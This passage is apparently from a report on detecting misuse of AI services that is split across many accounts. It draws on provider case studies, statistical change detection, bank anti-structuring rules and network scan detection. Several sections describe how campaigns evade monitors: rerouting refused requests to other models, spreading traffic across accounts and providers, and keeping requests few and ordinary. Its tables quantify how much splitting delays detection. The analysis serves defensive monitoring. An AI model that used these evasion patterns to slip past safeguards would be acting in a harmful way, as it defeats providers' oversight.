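Anthropic's biology cases involve the same kind of resale. In May 2026, its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The classifier had also blocked all the related exchanges, but the work was planned for a military institute, and Anthropic decided to investigate. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform used a service that kept no record of conversations, which leaves little history for a stateful monitor to use. Anthropic found this network by following up on one blocked request, without needing a count.

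Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to send more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would probably refuse. A customer who learns to send the riskiest requests elsewhere produces fewer flags, which is a problem for any rate trigger.

In a second biology case, a reseller's account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer spent about an hour drafting a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the work was explicitly about weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. A monitor that adds up evidence for this account would combine the behaviour of all these customers. Anthropic connected the account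 to a banned group of accounts through shared login infrastructure.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Grouping activity by institution brings related work together, but most of that work is harmless.

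In the main fraud case, which was much larger, a Chinese app studio ran over 20 dating apps on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, while the studio advertised its service as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible within any exchange. The studio had spread its use over many throwaway organisations, most of them tied to proxy networks. Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through general enforcement against account abuse, which does not depend on recognising the fraud.

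### Campaigns across several companies

Some campaigns also divide their work among providers. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and short replies. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable, but the safeguards interfered, so it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Each company then has records of only part of the campaign, even if it links all of its own accounts correctly. Anthropic has found some operations only because of tips from outsiders, including one from OpenAI about an operation in Kenya.

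Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describe the same behaviour in a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They accuse six developers of deliberately spreading their operations across providers, platforms and access routes to avoid detection at any single point. Five of the six are among the seven that Anthropic names.

Google says in *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) that it has seen and mitigated frequent extraction attempts by private companies around the world. In one of them, Google identified over 100,000 prompts and says that its systems recognised the attack in real time. According to Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026), the prompts reportedly came in a single session. If so, the misuse was concentrated rather than spread thin, which would have made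 it much easier to detect.

### How far the published cases can be trusted

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing attacks on themselves. Ars Technica remarked that Google presents itself in its report as both victim and hero. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, and in its June letter it urged the US government to penalise Chinese developers that do so. The agencies' advisory gives the accusations some support, though it may rely partly on information from the same companies. Uren describes a whole market that supplies large networks of accounts, so the claim that they exist is easier to accept than the exact totals. The rates in the table depend on how Anthropic assigned exchanges to campaigns, which outsiders cannot check.

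The reports also contain only the campaigns that someone caught. Nobody can work out a detection rate from these reports, since the number of undetected campaigns is unknown. Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable and novel rather than typical.

This matters most for misuse that needs little volume. The smallest distillation campaign that Anthropic has reported took 150,000 exchanges, but one of the weak models that Russinovich and colleagues tested completed an attack after sending three questions to a strong model. At the rate of Moonshot's relay, a single account could send 500 requests in three months, which might be plenty for a person with some skill. Companies have caught some quiet campaigns, including those of the malware developer and the Bangladeshi propagandist. But the developer's requests were partly revealing in themselves, and the propagandist's always had the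 same format. The signals in these reports would probably not expose someone whose requests were few, varied and indistinguishable from ordinary work.

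## How much can statistics recover from weak signals?

A monitor that keeps a running total of weak evidence can catch misuse that no single day would reveal. If an account's flags rise from 0.2 to 0.5 a day, a rule that triggers at five flags in a day would take about sixteen years on average to detect the increase. A running total with a similar rate of false alarms would take under three months. Most of that advantage disappears when a campaign splits the same activity across twenty accounts, especially if the provider doesn't know which accounts belong together.

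These methods add up a difference between harmful and ordinary use, so they can't expose a campaign made entirely of matched benign requests.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose 100 of a service's million accounts are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 harmful accounts and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. Catching all 100 harmful accounts would barely change this. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless accounts.

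Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using a hypothetical small office network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson also doubted that anyone would keep reading such alarms, since studies of control rooms in power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms are false. An AI provider can have another model read the alarms first. That model won't stop reading them because most are false, but it makes mistakes too.

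Repeated evidence helps much more than a slightly better detector. In the million-account example, an alert is 90 times as likely for a harmful account as for a harmless one, so it raises the odds of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 110. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the account, the probability of harm rises to about 45%, and a third raises it to almost 99%. Each alert multiplies the odds, or equivalently adds to their logarithm, so a monitor can keep a running total indefinitely.

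### Keeping a running total

Factory engineers faced a similar problem when they wanted to notice that a machine had gone slightly out of adjustment. The earliest method, from the 1920s and 1930s, raised an alarm when the latest measurement fell outside fixed limits. A rule of five flags in a day works the same way, because it forgets everything at midnight. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which carries evidence forward. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the usual form:

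Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ)]), starting from W₀ = 0

Here Xₙ is the number of flags on day n, f₀ is the probability of that number if the account is behaving normally, and f₁ is its probability if misuse is under way. The total rises on days when the number of flags is more likely under misuse and falls when it is more likely under normal behaviour. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold b. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long innocent history can't offset later signs of misuse.

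The threshold determines how often the monitor raises false alarms. For an innocent account, the average time between them is at least e^b days. Once misuse begins, the average delay before an alarm is roughly

delay ≈ b / I

where I is the information gained per day, meaning the average daily rise in the total during misuse. (Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀.) Caution is therefore cheap when I is large. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the threshold, so if I is 0.158 it costs about 15 more days.

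Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that as the limit on false alarms gets stricter, simple rules of this kind come close to the shortest worst-case delay possible for any rule. Moustakides later proved that the cumulative sum is exactly optimal by this measure. Both results assume that the days are independent and that the monitor knows f₀ and f₁. Under those conditions, a cleverer calculation on the same daily counts would not remove a long delay.

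A cumulative sum also needs little storage, because it keeps only one number per account from day to day. In principle, a provider that deletes conversations after 30 days could keep that number for longer.

### One account

Suppose an account's ordinary work sets off a false flag every five days on average, or 0.2 a day, and misuse raises the rate of flags to 0.5 a day. If the flags arrive independently, their daily number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. Each flag then adds 0.916, the logarithm of 0.5/0.2, to the cumulative sum, and each day subtracts 0.3. On average, the sum falls by 0.117 a day without misuse and rises by 0.158 a day during misuse.

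At the higher rate, the account reaches five flags in a day about once in 5,800 days. An innocent account does so about once in 443,000 days, so a million innocent accounts would produce roughly two false alarms a day. With a threshold of 13.0, the natural logarithm of 443,000, a cumulative sum guarantees an average interval between false alarms at least as long. Dividing that threshold by 0.158 gives an average detection delay of about 82 days.

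Most of this gain comes from combining flags from more than one day. A rule that counts flags over each calendar month, with a threshold of 18, would have slightly fewer false alarms than the daily rule. It would catch the account in about 120 days, which is slower than the cumulative sum but much faster than 5,800 days.

The 82-day delay is an upper estimate, because a threshold of 13 is stricter than the false-alarm limit requires. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) gives more precise formulas, which lower the threshold to about 10.9 and the delay to about 62 days.

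A more serious problem is that a provider doesn't know in advance how large the rise will be. A cumulative sum tuned to 0.5 flags a day drifts downwards when the actual rate is below about 0.33, so it may miss a rise this small almost indefinitely. One tuned to a very small rise reacts slowly to a large one. A provider can run several sums at once with different settings, but each adds some false alarms.

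### Twenty accounts

If the campaign spreads its 0.3 extra flags a day evenly over twenty accounts, each account's rate rises only from its ordinary 0.2 to 0.215. The five-flags rule would then catch a given account once in about 312,000 days, hardly more often than it flags an innocent one. The table shows how a cumulative sum would do if the provider tuned it to the new rates and kept the same limit on false alarms.

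| Arrangement | Flags per day | Information per day | Delay, simple formula | Delay, finer formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.158 | 82 days | 62 days |
| Twenty accounts, linked | 4.0 to 4.3 in total | 0.011 | 1,200 days | 680 days |
| Twenty accounts, not linked | 0.2 to 0.215 each | 0.00055 | 24,000 days | 8,200 days |

The last row gives the average delay for any one account. The first alarm among the twenty accounts would come sooner, though probably still after years, and it would not identify the other nineteen.

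For a small rise in flags, the information per day is roughly the square of the extra daily flags, divided by twice the ordinary daily rate. Dividing the extra flags among twenty accounts therefore cuts the information from each account by a factor of up to 400. Linking the accounts lets the provider add up their evidence, which recovers a factor of 20. The rest is lost because the campaign's 0.3 flags a day must now be detected among the 4.0 ordinary flags a day from all twenty accounts, instead of the 0.2 from one.

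The result would be different if one person had split all of their activity, ordinary and harmful, among the twenty accounts. Merging the accounts would then restore the original 0.5 flags a day, and the delay would return to 82 days if the provider compared that total with what is normal for one person. So linkage helps most when the accounts contain little besides the campaign, and less with a proxy network, whose accounts also carry other customers' traffic.

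A provider that can't link accounts can't make up for that by testing every possible group. A million accounts contain about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ different groups of twenty. To keep the total across all these groups at about two false alarms a day, the provider would have to raise the threshold from 13 to about 233. Even with unlimited computing power, the simple formula gives a detection delay of about 21,000 days, nearly as long as when the provider checks accounts one by one. A shared payment card or login address is valuable because the provider can use it to choose which group to test.

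Ramtin and colleagues prove a more general limit. Making false alarms ten times rarer usually adds only a fixed number of days to the detection delay, provided the size of the change stays the same. This rule fails if the change shrinks as the provider tightens its limit on false alarms. In the worst case, the delay becomes comparable to the time between false alarms, and the provider can then learn very little from an alarm.

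### Detecting a campaign without finding its members

A provider may be able to learn that a campaign exists before it can tell which accounts are involved. The idea goes back to a story by the statistician John Tukey, in which a young researcher runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce an average of 12.5. Tukey used the term "higher criticism" for checking whether a whole collection of results contains more high scores than chance would produce.

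Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned the idea into a general test. For a misuse monitor, each account would get a score for how far its behaviour exceeds what is normal, and then a p-value, the probability that an innocent account would score at least as high. The monitor sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

HC = max over i of √n × [i/n − p₍ᵢ₎] / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

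where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest. This compares the share of accounts beyond a cut-off with the share that chance would put there, measures the excess in standard deviations, and repeats the comparison at every cut-off in a chosen range. The largest excess is the result. The monitor doesn't need to know beforehand how many accounts the campaign uses or how far their scores have moved.

Simpler approaches miss campaigns of this kind. If 100 accounts in a million each score 2.1 standard deviations too high, they raise the total for the whole service by only 0.2 of that total's standard deviation. Looking at the highest scores doesn't help much either, because the highest score among a million innocent accounts is usually close to 5 standard deviations above average.

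How large must the shift be? Donoho and Jin write the harmful share of accounts as n^(−β) and the shift, in standard deviations, as √(2r log n). As n grows, detection becomes possible when r exceeds a boundary first found by Yuri Ingster:

ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

Higher criticism eventually succeeds everywhere above the boundary, and no test succeeds below it. For 100 accounts in a million, β is 2/3, so the boundary is r = 1/6 and the shift there is √(2 × 1/6 × 13.8), or about 2.1 standard deviations.

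Identifying individual members requires a larger shift. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) puts the boundary at r = β, which is about 4.3 standard deviations for the same campaign. The table shows both boundaries for campaigns of different sizes in a service with a million accounts.

| Accounts in the campaign | Shift needed to detect it | Shift needed to identify members |
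|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

Using more accounts makes a campaign easier to detect if each account's shift stays the same. But a campaign with a fixed amount of work can spread it over more accounts, which lowers each account's shift faster than it lowers the shift needed for detection. Going from 10 accounts to 100 would cut each account's shift by a factor of ten, while the shift needed for detection would fall only from 3.1 to 2.1.

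The difference between a shift of 2.1 and one of 4.3 matters a great deal when the provider decides whom to ban. A cut-off at 4.3 would be expected to flag about nine innocent accounts in either case, along with fewer than two of the 100 harmful accounts if their shift is 2.1, or about 50 if it is 4.3. Finding practically all of the harmful accounts without error would take a shift of about 8.3.

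Identifying members also takes much longer than detecting the campaign. When a provider adds up flags over time, the shift grows with the square root of the number of days, so doubling the shift takes four times as long. If each of the 100 accounts had 0.015 extra flags a day on top of an ordinary 0.2, as in the twenty-account example, its score would take about eleven years to reach 2.1 standard deviations and 45 years to reach 4.3.

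Knowing that a campaign exists could justify looking for shared payment details or assigning more reviewers, but not banning any particular account. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) uses the two methods together. It runs a cumulative sum on each stream of data, turns the results into p-values and combines them with higher criticism. With each account on an AI service as a stream, this could detect a slow change in a few unknown accounts, although it still wouldn't identify them when the change is small.

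### Where real traffic breaks the assumptions

These calculations assume that flags arrive independently, but real ones often come in bunches, like those from the nurse's questions about overdoses. Suppose the ordinary 0.2 flags a day always arrive three at a time. An innocent account then reaches five flags in a day about once in 470 days instead of once in 443,000. The cumulative sum with a threshold of 13 would raise a false alarm on each account roughly every 2,000 days, or about 500 a day across a million such accounts. The provider could raise the threshold or count each bunch as one event, but either change would slow detection of an actual campaign.

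Accounts' scores are also correlated. A new model, a news story or a popular prompt template can change what thousands of unrelated people ask on the same day, and a classifier update can change everyone's flags at once. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), reports that applying the test directly can work poorly when the scores are strongly correlated. A modified version can make use of the correlations, but only if the analyst knows them or can estimate them accurately, which seems hard when they change with every product release.

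Higher criticism is even more sensitive to the monitor's baseline for normal use. In theory, nine innocent accounts in a million would score above a cut-off of 4.3 standard deviations. If the real number is 18, because some people have unusual but legitimate jobs, the count is about three standard deviations above what was expected and looks like a campaign. Donoho and Jin had a related problem with genetic data, where the theoretical distribution did not match the measurements, so they recentred and rescaled the scores to fit the data. A provider could do the same, but this mostly corrects the middle of the distribution, and a rare campaign has to be found among the extreme scores.

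Comparing each account with its own past avoids some of this, as long as the account wasn't being misused then and its baseline hasn't drifted. Donoho and Jin describe a disease-surveillance system that ranks each area's current case count against its earlier counts. With T earlier periods, the smallest p-value this can produce is 1/(T + 1). For a year of daily counts that is 1 in 366, but the cut-off at 4.3 standard deviations corresponds to about 1 in 110,000. An account would need some 300 years of daily history to reach that from its own counts alone, so the provider has to pool many accounts or assume a shape for the distribution.

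The normal distribution is a poor assumption for accounts with few flags. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) finds that the theory applies to counts only when the expected count for each account is larger than the logarithm of the number of accounts. For a million accounts, that is about 14 flags each, which take 70 days to collect at 0.2 flags a day. Misuse that lasts only a few weeks may therefore not produce enough data for the boundary to apply.

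Even with ideal data, the boundary describes what happens as the number of accounts grows without limit. Donoho and Jin warn in their 2004 paper that the samples needed near it can be enormous. In one case that is detectable in theory, even with ten billion tests, the expected excess at the best cut-off was smaller than the largest excess that chance alone typically produces. The test did better further from the boundary. In their 2015 review, they simulated a million scores, 1,000 of them shifted by 2 standard deviations, and the test clearly distinguished these simulations from ones with no shifted scores.

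A campaign of 100 accounts with a shift of 2.1 lies on the detection boundary, so a service with a million accounts would probably miss it. A shift of about 3 is more realistic. At that level, a cut-off at 4.5 would flag about seven harmful accounts and three innocent ones. The provider would therefore have a few good leads as soon as it noticed the campaign, but more than 90 of the 100 members would still be below the cut-off.

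## What did banks learn from customers who split transactions?

Banks and their regulators learned that a fixed reporting threshold is easy to avoid unless other rules support it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split larger sums to stay below that. The government now makes banks add up related deposits and report suspicious activity below the threshold, and it treats deliberate splitting as a crime. These rules expose a lot of splitting, but they also produce millions of reports that investigators never open, and they can catch people who got their money legally. The same approach applies best to AI services where the misuse depends on volume.

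### The $10,000 report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, and the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972. When a customer deposits or withdraws more than that in cash in a day, the bank files a currency transaction report, which identifies the people involved but doesn't accuse them of anything. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, and police and tax investigators can search them. In this report's terms, the threshold is a rate trigger measured in dollars instead of flags, with a one-day window.

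Splitting cash to avoid the report is called structuring, or smurfing when several people make the deposits. The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report it, he bought cashier's cheques from nearby banks, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank, so that no bank received a reportable amount.

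### Adding up the pieces

Since 1987 the Treasury has required banks to add up related transactions. Under *Aggregation*, in the eCFR (the government's online copy of federal regulations), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count toward that total.

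The words "by or for" mean that the bank totals transactions both by the person who makes them and by the person who benefits from them. If three people each pay $4,000 into one woman's account, she receives $12,000. If one man pays $4,000 into each of three people's accounts, he has paid in $12,000, but a bank that totaled only by account would miss him because no account receives more than $4,000.

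The bank also has to know that the transactions are related. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* considers a customer who wired cash through two agents of one company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other's transaction, but the company knew about both. Banks differ in when they identify the person bringing in the cash. In interviews for *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), some banks said they do so at any amount, and one starts at $500. Three large banks don't ask who the person is when the amount is below $10,000, so they would have trouble noticing the man with three deposits.

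Aggregation also stops at the end of the business day and at the edge of the bank. It would not have caught Ratzlaf.

### Making the splitting itself a crime

Before 1986, several federal appeals courts did not treat structuring as a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Congress then added *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* to the U.S. Code. It forbids splitting transactions at "one or more" financial institutions to evade a report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the activity is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

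FinCEN's definition of structuring covers transactions of any amount, at any number of banks, over any number of days, by a person acting alone or with others. The offence therefore covers a whole campaign of split transactions. But a broad definition doesn't help a bank find the transactions that make up the campaign, and guilt depends on the customer's purpose, which is hard to infer from a deposit slip.

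Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports. The Supreme Court still reversed his conviction, five to four, because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement eight months later, so a person can now be convicted for structuring transactions to avoid a report, even if the money came from a legal source.

### Reports based on suspicion

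In 1992, Congress authorised the Treasury to require suspicious activity reports, which don't depend on the $10,000 threshold. The current rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), has a lower threshold of $5,000, which can be the total of several transactions. Above that threshold, a bank must report a transaction if it has reason to suspect that the customer designed it to evade the currency report. It must also report a transaction that departs from that customer's baseline and has no reasonable explanation.

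The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report, and it must keep the supporting records for five years. An investigator can use those records to review a slow scheme from the beginning, whereas Anthropic deletes most conversations after 30 days.

Investigators value having both currency reports and suspicious activity reports. Many of those GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the currency report and change their behaviour to avoid it, which makes them more likely to appear in a suspicious activity report. Because the threshold is public, evasion tends to show up as repeated deposits just below $10,000. A drawback of AI providers keeping their thresholds secret is that evasion won't produce a similar cluster.

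### Counting by card, device, address and payee

Fraud teams at banks and payment companies have to judge payments within seconds, so they rely heavily on automatic counters called velocity checks. These checks count the same payments in several ways at once, because fraud that produces low numbers in one count often produces a high number in another. The table gives invented examples, with the highest count that any single card, device, address or payee would reach.

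| Activity in one day | Per card | Per device | Per delivery address | Per payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copied card used from 15 devices at 15 shops | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 stolen cards used from one device at 40 shops | 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 stolen cards used from 12 devices, with all goods sent to one house | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 30 deceived people who each pay the same account | 1 | 1 | none | 30 |

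Each counter can also run over several time windows. A ten-minute window catches someone testing stolen cards in a burst, while a 30-day window catches a payee who receives one odd payment a day. Avoiding all the counters means spreading the activity over every key and every window, which is much harder than spreading it over one.

Extra counters also flag more innocent people. Four keys with three windows each make twelve counters. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of customers and the mistakes are independent, the twelve together wrongly flag about 1.2%. Families share devices and blocks of flats share an address, so the team has to set a separate threshold for each key.

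### Connecting accounts

A counter can group payments by only one key at a time. Fraud teams follow links from one key to the next by drawing a graph in which accounts, devices, addresses and cards are points, with a line between any two that occur together. If account A shares a device with B, and B shares a card with C, all three fall into one group, even though A and C share no device or card. The team can then add up evidence across the group, as in the earlier example of twenty linked accounts. The graph also shows payment patterns, such as many accounts sending money to one.

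The same chaining can link thousands of unrelated people who use a single office network, so a good system gives a link less weight the more accounts share it.

Currency reports can become harder to use when banks group too many parties together. One bank told GAO about aggregated reports naming more than 750 people and businesses, and investigators complained that such reports can mix unrelated transactions and obscure the trail of money. In 2023, police and other agencies accessed 52% of the reports that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all reports. The higher rate isn't necessarily evidence that aggregation helps, since GAO warns that a report with more names may simply match more searches.

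### Accounts with a good history

In bust-out fraud, a customer opens a credit account, uses it modestly and pays on time for months or years. The lender raises the credit limit, and the customer then spends all of it at once and disappears. If the lender scored the account on its last 90 days of behaviour, the account would score best on the day before the fraud.

A monitor that lets good behaviour offset later suspicion is vulnerable to a bust-out, in which a customer builds a good record and then exploits it. A cumulative sum avoids this weakness, but it takes time to rise, and a bust-out may be over in an afternoon. A bank can sometimes hold a large payment for review. An AI provider can also delay an answer, but it can't take the answer back once the user has read it.

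In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher reporting thresholds for customers a bank has known longer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). This would spare many established businesses, most of them presumably honest, from reports, but it would also make an old account more valuable to a money launderer.

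### What the reports cost

Financial institutions filed 20.5 million currency reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Members of Congress put the cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at an estimated $59 billion a year in a June 2026 letter (summarised by the law firm Orrick, 2026). They were arguing for lighter rules, so the figure needs some caution.

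GAO's audit is the best evidence on what investigators get from currency reports. GAO analysed the 167 million reports filed over ten years and surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to them, of which 60% replied. Agencies had opened only about 5.4% of the reports through FinCEN's search portal. The measure is rough because one download can count as opening up to 5,000 reports, while reading a summary on the results page doesn't count.

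Currency reports are very poor at alerting investigators to new cases. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, opened about 35 cases a year that began with one, when institutions were filing around 18 million a year. The reports are much more useful as records. GAO estimates that 91% of agencies consider them important, mostly for looking up people already under investigation. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS found currency reports on the main subject in nearly 67% of its criminal investigations. This suggests that old request logs may be worth keeping for AI providers, even if they would be poor at flagging new misuse.

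None of these numbers is a false-positive rate. Filing a currency report doesn't mean accusing the customer of anything, so a report that nobody opens isn't a false positive. Suspicious activity reports are based on suspicion, and from 2019 to 2023 they listed more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year. But agencies have had difficulty linking reports to the outcomes of cases, so it's unclear from these figures how many of those customers were evading anything.

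Some people split deposits for reasons unrelated to crime. The Supreme Court gave the example of a small business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. It also mentioned people who fear that a report will attract burglars, or who want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Since 1994 the law has prohibited even these people from splitting deposits if they mean to avoid the report. A shop that takes in $9,000 in cash on most days and deposits it each time will also look like it is structuring, even if its owner never thinks about the threshold.

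The government has since softened its approach. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 lets the IRS seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the person was hiding some other crime. In guidance that didn't change the law, FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators told banks that they don't need to file a suspicious activity report on deposits near $10,000 unless they have some reason to suspect evasion.

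The threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026. Inflation has made it much stricter. The 1972 amount was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023, and using that figure would have removed at least 90% of reports in every year since 2014. A fixed limit on flags would similarly become stricter as people used AI more. A Senate bill would raise the threshold to $30,000, according to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025). FinCEN has lowered it in some places. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) describes an order that requires certain businesses in parts of eight counties to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 2027.

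### Cash adds up, but requests don't

A bank that finds all the pieces of a divided $100,000 can add them up to get the total, whoever made the deposits. Requests to a language model have no common unit, like dollars, for a provider to add up. The provider can count flagged requests instead, but a well-divided task may produce none. The total number of requests is no better as a measure of harm, since an attacker may need only a few while an honest programmer sends thousands.

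Distillation is the exception, because a provider that has linked the accounts can add up their exchanges much as a bank adds up deposits.

A ban on splitting would also be harder for AI services to apply than for banks. Few people have a reason to keep their deposits below a particular figure, but almost everybody who works with a chatbot splits jobs into smaller requests. A provider could ban only splitting meant to evade its safeguards, and would then need evidence of the user's intent. Providers occasionally have such evidence, as when the OpenAI user asked for malware, was refused, and then asked for its components.

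Money also leaves a trail between accounts. If twenty people deposit cash for one person, the money still has to reach that person, so the bank can often add up the payments by recipient. Someone who uses twenty AI accounts can combine the answers on their own computer, where the provider has no record of them.

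## What did network security learn from slow and distributed attacks?

Network-security researchers learned that slow attacks are easier to catch when a monitor counts evidence per event instead of per hour, and that an attack divided among many machines can show up in the totals for a whole site. Both methods worked well against network scanning and password guessing, where attackers fail much more often than honest users. Detectors that looked for anything unusual were much less successful outside the laboratory.

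### Scans too slow for the window

An attacker often starts by scanning a network, contacting many addresses to find machines that run a vulnerable service. Early detectors counted these contacts. The Network Security Monitor, described in 1990, flagged any outside address that connected to more than 15 machines within a set time. Snort, a widely used free detector, by default flagged any address that contacted five machines within 60 seconds.

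These are rate triggers. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) points out that an attacker who knows the time window can avoid them by scanning more slowly. The triggers also flag harmless search engines, which contact many web servers in a short time.

A monitor with a longer window would catch slower scans, but it would have to store every connection for longer. *Practical Automated Detection of Stealthy Portscans* (Staniford, Hoagland and McAlerney, 2002) proposed storing only the unusual ones. Its system scored each packet by the negative logarithm of its probability at that site. With logarithms to base 2, a combination of addresses and ports that occurs once in a thousand packets scores about 10, and one that occurs once in a million scores about 20. The system kept high-scoring packets for longer, up to days or weeks, and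 grouped those that seemed related, even if they came from different sources.

An AI provider could similarly keep flagged requests longer than the rest. But a campaign made of matched benign requests would contain nothing unusual, so the provider would delete the campaign's records first.

### A test without a clock

Jung and colleagues found a simpler approach that relies on scanners not knowing which addresses are in use. Most of a scanner's attempts therefore fail, while an honest visitor usually has a correct address and gets through. The method applies a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to choose between two explanations using as few observations as possible.

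For each outside source, the monitor keeps a likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(outcomes so far | scanner) / P(outcomes so far | honest visitor)

The ratio starts at 1. Each time the source contacts a local address it has not tried before, the monitor updates the ratio:

after a failure, Λ is multiplied by (1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)

after a success, Λ is multiplied by θ₁/θ₀

Here θ₀ is the probability that an honest visitor's attempt succeeds, and θ₁ is the same probability for a scanner. The operator also chooses a tolerable chance of false alarm, α, and a desired chance of detection, β. The monitor classifies the source as a scanner when Λ reaches β/α, and as honest when Λ falls to (1 − β)/(1 − α). Between these thresholds, it waits for more evidence.

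Jung and colleagues set θ₀ to 0.8, θ₁ to 0.2, α to 0.01 and β to 0.99. With these values, a failure multiplies the ratio by 4, a success divides it by 4, and the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. Three failures in a row bring the ratio to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, which is above the upper threshold and raises an alarm. Each success along the way requires one more failure, so five failures and one success also raise an alarm.

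The calculation doesn't include time, so four failures count the same whether they take a second or a month, as long as the monitor still has a record of the first when the fourth arrives. Someone who scans more slowly is caught later but learns no more about the network before then.

### Results on real traffic

Jung and colleagues tested the method on day-long records from two research laboratories. The table shows results from the larger one, the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, which had about 6,000 machines. The laboratory already ran a detector called Bro (now Zeek), which flagged a source once it had tried to reach 20 different addresses. The comparison leaves out worms and some other hostile traffic that the laboratory had not set Bro to check for scanning.

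| Detector | Scanners found | Alarms that were correct | Average addresses contacted before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 96.0% | 96.3% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15.0% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 12.6% | 61.5% | 14.1 |

The first column makes the sequential test look better than it should. Jung and colleagues had no independent list of scanners, so they counted a source as a suspected scanner if more than 80% of the addresses it tried had failed. The test also looks for failures, and they admit that this argument is "nearly circular". A more convincing result is that the test found all 121 scanners that Bro had flagged, after about a fifth as many contacts as Bro needed.

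The share of correct alarms also depends on how common attacks are. In the full data, about 16,900 sources contacted at least four of the laboratory's machines, and about 14,100 of them were hostile. The test wrongly flagged 33 of the 2,811 benign sources, or 1.2%. In the earlier example of an AI service with 100 harmful accounts among a million, this error rate would make almost every alarm false.

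Raising the threshold would fix this in principle but may not in practice. For an alarm to be 99% likely to be correct when one account in 10,000 is harmful, Λ has to reach about 990,000, which takes ten failures in a row instead of four. But 29 of the 33 false alarms came from web crawlers and from proxies, which relay other people's connections. These sources fail repeatedly for reasons unrelated to an attack, so they may reach ten failures too.

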